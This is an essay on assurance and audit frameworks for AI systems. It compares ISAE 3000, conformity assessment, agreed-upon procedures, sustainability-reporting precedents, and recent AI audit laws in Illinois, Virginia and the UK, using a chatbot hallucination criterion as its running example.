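Under ISAE 3000, the assessor first has to establish that the criterion is suitable, because no recognised body issued it. The specialists work for the assessor, who has to check that they are competent and objective. Since the assessor's own team does the measuring, this is a direct engagement. The assessor checks that the logs are complete and has someone regrade part of the sample. Three missed hallucinations would be material, because they would bring the total to 13 and change the result from a pass to "undecided".

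The opinion might read: "In our opinion, version 4 of the chatbot passed the criterion in the appendix, with hallucinations in 10 of 1,000 answers." The appendix would contain the full criterion.

On the engineers' route, somebody first has to split the criterion into three parts. The definition of a hallucination and the 2% limit become a product requirement. The instructions for drawing and grading answers become a test method, and a laboratory has to show that it gets consistent results when it uses the method. The quarterly retests and expiry dates become rules of a certification scheme, which needs an owner, such as an association of insurers. An accreditation body then assesses the laboratory, usually by watching it grade some answers.

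The laboratory reports 10 hallucinations in 1,000 answers, with a 95% upper bound of about 1.7% on the hallucination rate. A certifier reviews the report and issues a certificate, which it can suspend if the insurer changes the model without retesting it. An insurer that only wants confirmation of a past result, such as "the chatbot passed in March", could go to an accredited verification body instead.

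Setting up a conformity assessment scheme makes little sense for one chatbot, but it would probably be cheaper for fifty similar ones, since nobody would have to establish the criterion's suitability separately for each. ISAE 3000 is better for new or unusual claims, which is why Brown doesn't want to rely on conformity assessment alone.

If a criterion is complete, an accountant and a laboratory should reach the same verdict. Suppose the insurer withholds 5 of the 1,000 answers and the specialists find 10 hallucinations in the other 995. The criterion counts withheld answers as hallucinated, so both would count 15 and conclude "undecided". Without that rule, the accountant might issue a qualified opinion while the laboratory reported 10 in 995.

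### Agreed-upon procedures

Sometimes a company wants independent evidence for a claim that nobody knows how to judge. For example, a tutoring company might say its chatbot "supports students in distress" when psychologists have not agreed on what good support from a chatbot would be. An assessor should refuse to give assurance on this claim, but an accountant could still carry out agreed-upon procedures under ISRS 4400, the IAASB standard for such work, or its American counterpart.

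The accountant and the company agree on a list of steps, and the company acknowledges that they suit its purpose. The accountant performs the steps and reports what they produced:

| Procedure | Finding |
|---|---|
| Count the conversations in the March logs | 41,210 |
| Draw 5,000 at random and count those in which the student used any of 40 listed phrases about self-harm | 31 |
| Count how many of those 31 include a helpline number | 22 |
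| Compare the chatbot version in those 31 with the release records | 3 do not match |

The report ends there, and the accountant can't add that the chatbot "responds appropriately", because findings have to be facts that someone else could verify. For the same reason, the list of steps can't include "decide whether the answer was kind".

A school might learn more from this table than from an opinion, since it shows that 9 of the 31 conversations did not include a helpline number. But the search would miss a student who used none of the 40 phrases, and the company can propose steps it expects to do well on. ISRS 4400 doesn't itself require the accountant to be independent, although the report has to address independence. The company might also advertise the chatbot as "independently checked", so the contract should require the company to publish the findings in full.

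Agreed-upon procedures are most useful as a first step towards a criterion. If a group of schools wrote the list and ten tutoring companies used it, the schools would learn whether 22 out of 31 is a typical result and could then argue about a minimum. New York's hiring law already works a bit like this, since it prescribes a ratio but sets no minimum.

### The sustainability precedent

Brown's last step relies on precedents in other fields. The closest is sustainability reporting, in which companies publish figures on matters such as emissions and working conditions.

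In sustainability reporting, several bodies write the criteria for reports. The Global Reporting Initiative (GRI) published its first guidelines in 2000, the International Sustainability Standards Board (ISSB) issued its first two standards in 2023, and the EU has its own standards. A separate body, the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB), writes the rules for checking the reports. Its standard, ISSA 5000, was published in November 2024 and applies to reporting periods that begin on or after 15 December 2026.

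Separating the rules on what to report from the rules on checking it has worked well in some respects. Assessors can use ISSA 5000 with any suitable reporting criteria, including assessors who aren't accountants, if they follow rules on ethics and quality as demanding as those for accountants. The ISSB can change what a company must report without changing the rules on who may check it. The ISSB also took over a set of standards for 77 industries, so a bank and a mine can report different things under the same general rules. AI criteria need similar industry standards for hospitals and insurers.

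But the separation did not produce a single set of criteria. Under GRI's standards, a company whose factory pollutes a river would report any significant effect on villages downstream. Under the ISSB's, it would report the pollution only if that could affect the company's own prospects, for example through a fine. An assurance provider could give both reports a clean opinion, even if only one mentions the villages.

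A single set of criteria can allow two different answers. Suppose a company uses 10,000 megawatt-hours of electricity from a grid that emits 0.4 tonnes of carbon dioxide per megawatt-hour. Its emissions are 4,000 tonnes when calculated from the grid's average. If it buys renewable energy certificates for all of that electricity, its emissions are zero under another accepted method. Since 2015, companies that follow the widely used Greenhouse Gas Protocol have been expected to report both figures where such certificates exist. An assessor can confirm both, but a company that advertises only the zero will still mislead people, like the lender that publishes only its most flattering fairness measure.

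Getting from GRI's first guidelines to ISSA 5000 also took 24 years, and most assured sustainability reports still receive only limited assurance. The EU had planned to require reasonable assurance eventually, but lawmakers dropped this and the planned mandatory sector standards in a package of cuts they agreed in December 2025. The precedent supports Brown on the design but gives little reason to expect quick results.

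The EU's carbon market is a more encouraging example. Regulators prescribe how a power station or factory measures its emissions, and an accredited verifier must give reasonable assurance on the total. The rules also set a materiality threshold of 5% of reported emissions for most sites and 2% for those that emit more than 500,000 tonnes a year, so verifiers know what size of error matters. Vague rules were impractical from the start because companies pay for each tonne. A tonne of carbon dioxide is also easier to define than a hallucination, but an AI regulator could copy the combination of prescribed measurement, accredited verification and a fixed materiality threshold.

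### Who should issue and revise shared criteria

Four types of organisation could issue criteria for many companies to share.

| Issuer | Public consultation | Revision | Additions for a sector | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standards bodies, such as ISO | Public drafts; national members comment and vote | ISO reviews each standard at least every five years | Separate parts or new standards | Slow, and companies supply many of the experts |
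| Professional institutes, such as the AICPA | Public drafts with a comment period | When the institute decides | Extra criteria alongside the general ones | They know more about auditing than about AI |
| Regulators | Usually a legal duty; New York held two hearings on its hiring rule | Can be quick, but old limits often survive | Good within the regulator's own sector | Politics, and rules that stop at the border |
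| Industry consortia, such as AIUC's | Each sets its own rules | Fast; quarterly for AIUC-1 | Whatever members will pay for | Members may favour criteria they already meet |

No existing assurance system suits every part of a criterion, because the parts become outdated at different rates. The definition of a hallucination might last ten years, whereas test questions can leak in a month.

For insurance chatbots, a standards body could define hallucination and specify the test method. The insurance regulator could set the 2% limit, since it can consult customers as well as companies and has the authority to decide when they disagree. A consortium or laboratory could replace the test questions every quarter. Professional institutes could write the guidance Brown asks for on sampling and materiality when a system's outputs vary.

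The issuer should be able to correct an unclear sentence quickly, but should seek comment before making any change that could alter a verdict. With each new version, the issuer should set a date when the old one stops applying. Additions for a sector should be allowed to tighten the general criterion but never relax it. For instance, a travel insurer could add a limit on wrong answers about medical cover, but couldn't raise the general limit to 5%.

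### Illinois requires audits but leaves the criteria to developers

Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which the governor signed on 6 July 2026, is the first American law to require annual audits of frontier AI developers. Lawmakers borrowed the accountants' vocabulary without choosing criteria. The audit requirement covers developers that have annual revenue above $500 million and use more than 10²⁶ calculations to train a model. California and New York regulate similar developers but don't require audits, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026), a note from the law firm Skadden.

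Auditors must follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", but the Act doesn't name a standard or a body that issues one. American accountants normally use that phrase for their rules on auditing financial statements, which are a poor fit for a developer's safety programme. The AICPA's attestation standards would be the natural choice, but an auditor could argue for ISAE 3000 or another standard. The Act also doesn't specify whether the auditor gives reasonable or limited assurance. Auditors must report whether the developer has "substantially complied" and describe any "material deviations", but the Act defines neither term.

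It is more specific about the auditor. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other. The developer chooses and pays the auditor, but may not make payment depend on the result. The auditor must have experience of employing or contracting people with technical expertise in the safety of frontier models, so an accounting firm could qualify through its experts. The auditor must also get all the material it reasonably needs, but the developer can require it to read documents on site and can restrict note-taking.

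The developer supplies most of the criteria. From 2028 it must publish a framework that describes how it defines and assesses thresholds for dangerous capabilities, reduces the risks, and incorporates national and international standards. The Act sets no thresholds and doesn't require any particular standard, but developers must comply with their own frameworks, so an audit can assess a model's behaviour if the framework is specific enough. An auditor could check a promise such as "We will add safeguards to any model that completes more than 20% of our weapons test," but would struggle to fail a developer that promises to release models only when "risks are acceptable."

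Developers have a financial reason to prefer the vaguer promise, since breaking their own framework can cost them up to $1 million the first time and $3 million after that. Cooley, another law firm, warns that audit reports could become "roadmaps for regulators" and evidence in lawsuits. The Act partly counters this incentive by requiring developers to publish and justify any material change to the framework within 30 days, and by prohibiting them from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk.

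The developer publishes the audit report with redactions, for example to protect trade secrets or public safety, and the Act also gives state officials access to a redacted version. The developer must describe and justify what it removes, as far as it safely can. If it redacts a threshold, outsiders cannot tell what the developer had to achieve.

The Act requires developers to register with the state from 1 January 2027, and its duties on frameworks and audits start on 1 January 2028. The law firms disagree about when the Act takes effect, with Levi and colleagues giving the first date and Cooley the second. Anyone who wants to offer the auditors better criteria has about a year.

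Illinois can accept a federal law, regulation or guidance document in place of its own Act if the federal requirements for independent audits and incident reports are substantially equivalent or stricter. A discussion draft in Congress would not qualify. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) covers executive actions and industry proposals as well as state and federal bills, so lawmakers have several models to choose from. But the Illinois test for equivalence doesn't mention thresholds, so Congress could pass a law that meets the test and still lets each developer write its own thresholds.

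### Virginia considered licensing the verifiers

Another approach is to license the organisations that check AI systems. An earlier version of a bill in the Virginia General Assembly (2026) would have required every "independent verification organization" to get a licence from the state's information technology agency. Licensed organisations would have assessed whether AI models and applications follow "standards reflecting best practices" for preventing injury and property damage.

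The law that passed, in the Virginia General Assembly's *2026 Uncodified Acts* (2026), only orders a study. It directs the state's Joint Commission on Technology and Science to evaluate whether such a framework is feasible and what effects it would have. The commission must consider, among other things, how large the risks are, whether "identifiable and measurable metrics" exist for them, and what standards already exist for reducing them.

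Brown says these questions match the structure of ISAE 3000 almost one for one, which is largely true of those about criteria and evidence. But ISAE 3000 doesn't address whether Virginia should license verifiers. Licensing would let the state remove a verifier that approves everyone, a power the standard doesn't provide.

Licensing verifiers would not fix vague criteria. Two licensed verifiers could interpret "best practices" differently, and a developer could hire the more lenient one. The state could prevent this by assigning verifiers to developers, but it would still need criteria to judge whether a verifier had done its job.

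The commission's report was due by 1 November 2026, and whether the report will lead to licensing is not yet clear. Some kind of law seems likely. Kutner (2026) reports in *Delegate* that Cliff Hayes, who chairs the commission, said in October that Virginia will regulate AI in 2027. He said this when a different state body, the Joint Legislative Audit and Review Commission, made its own recommendations on AI.

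### The UK wants to build a profession first

The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) compares three ways to improve the quality of AI assurance: certifying or registering individual assessors, certifying the processes they use, and accrediting their firms. The government prefers to start with individual assessors, and considers the market too immature to benefit fully from the other two approaches. The roadmap does not cover certification of AI products.

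Even the first option will take time. The government thinks it may be too early for a regulated professional body. Instead, it planned a consortium that would spend its first year on a voluntary code of ethics, a skills framework and a map of the information that assessors need. Professional certification or registration would come later, perhaps starting with auditors.

The case for waiting is strongest for process certification. The roadmap warns that certifying a method too early may suggest a consensus that doesn't exist and make the method harder to update. Certification can also be slow. The Common Criteria, an international scheme for certifying the security of technology products, takes six months to a year on average, by which time a company may have replaced its AI model.

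There is little to certify against, as one of the roadmap's examples shows. The roadmap suggests that a future certification could use ISO/IEC 24027, the document on measuring bias that is the basis for a BSI auditing service. But ISO/IEC 24027 is only a technical report, so somebody would have to turn it into a standard first.

Starting with people is sensible because skilled assessors write better criteria and notice bad ones sooner. But criteria are still necessary, because a certified auditor who has to judge "reasonable accuracy" will face the same problem as an uncertified one. The roadmap calls technical standards the "bedrock" of quality assurance but says it is unclear which standards AI systems and their assessors should meet.

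Some people want a profession devoted to AI rather than a new specialism within accounting. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, wants one that is "plural rather than in the hands of a few consultancies" (quoted in Brown). This concern is reasonable, since a few large firms dominated the first platform audits in Europe. The International Association of Algorithmic Auditors is already working on a code of conduct. Others are happy with the older model. The Transparency Coalition, an American advocacy group, predicts in *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* that AI auditors "will act like financial accounting firms".

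A new profession could demand technical skills that accountants rarely have, particularly for frontier models, where the higher AI Assurance Levels involve inspecting a model's internals. It could still take its rules on independence and reporting from ISAE 3000. Brown doesn't go so far as to say that accountants should do the work, which would be the weakest form of the argument. For now, the obvious answer seems to be a mixed team, in which the assurance specialist would be responsible for the opinion and the engineers could block it if the tests didn't support it.

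### Certification and government testing

Buyers like certificates because they are easy to ask for in a contract. Papakonstantinou and colleagues want independent certification of AI systems' benefits, and AIUC-1 already offers a certificate for AI agents. According to Cooley, Vietnam's AI law requires conformity assessments, audits and independent testing for high-risk systems before deployment and after significant changes.

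The argument for reusing existing systems also applies to certification, since the ISO/IEC 17000 series already has rules for it. But a certificate gives only a yes or no, while an assurance report can include more detailed findings, such as that the evidence on a chatbot's hallucinations is inconclusive and that it does poorly on flood insurance. Certification therefore needs a better criterion than an assurance report does, and it makes most sense for similar products with a settled pass mark.

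Direct government testing is a more serious alternative because it removes the client's influence over the assessor. NIST's face recognition tests worked without a private auditor. Government testers can also handle material that private firms probably shouldn't hold, such as a detailed test of whether a model can help someone build a biological weapon.

However, a government can't retest every insurer's chatbot each quarter. Laboratories also usually test the system a developer submits, which may differ from the one a hospital has installed. A ministry that is promoting its country's AI industry, or buying the product, might not want to publish a bad result. Its laboratory should therefore announce its criteria before testing and publish failures as well as passes, as any private assessor should.

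Government testing seems best for the few models whose failures could be catastrophic, and for producing tests that others can use. If NIST tested a model and an insurer built a chatbot on it, the insurer's assessor could rely on NIST's results for the model and focus on the policy documents, the prompt and the answers customers receive.
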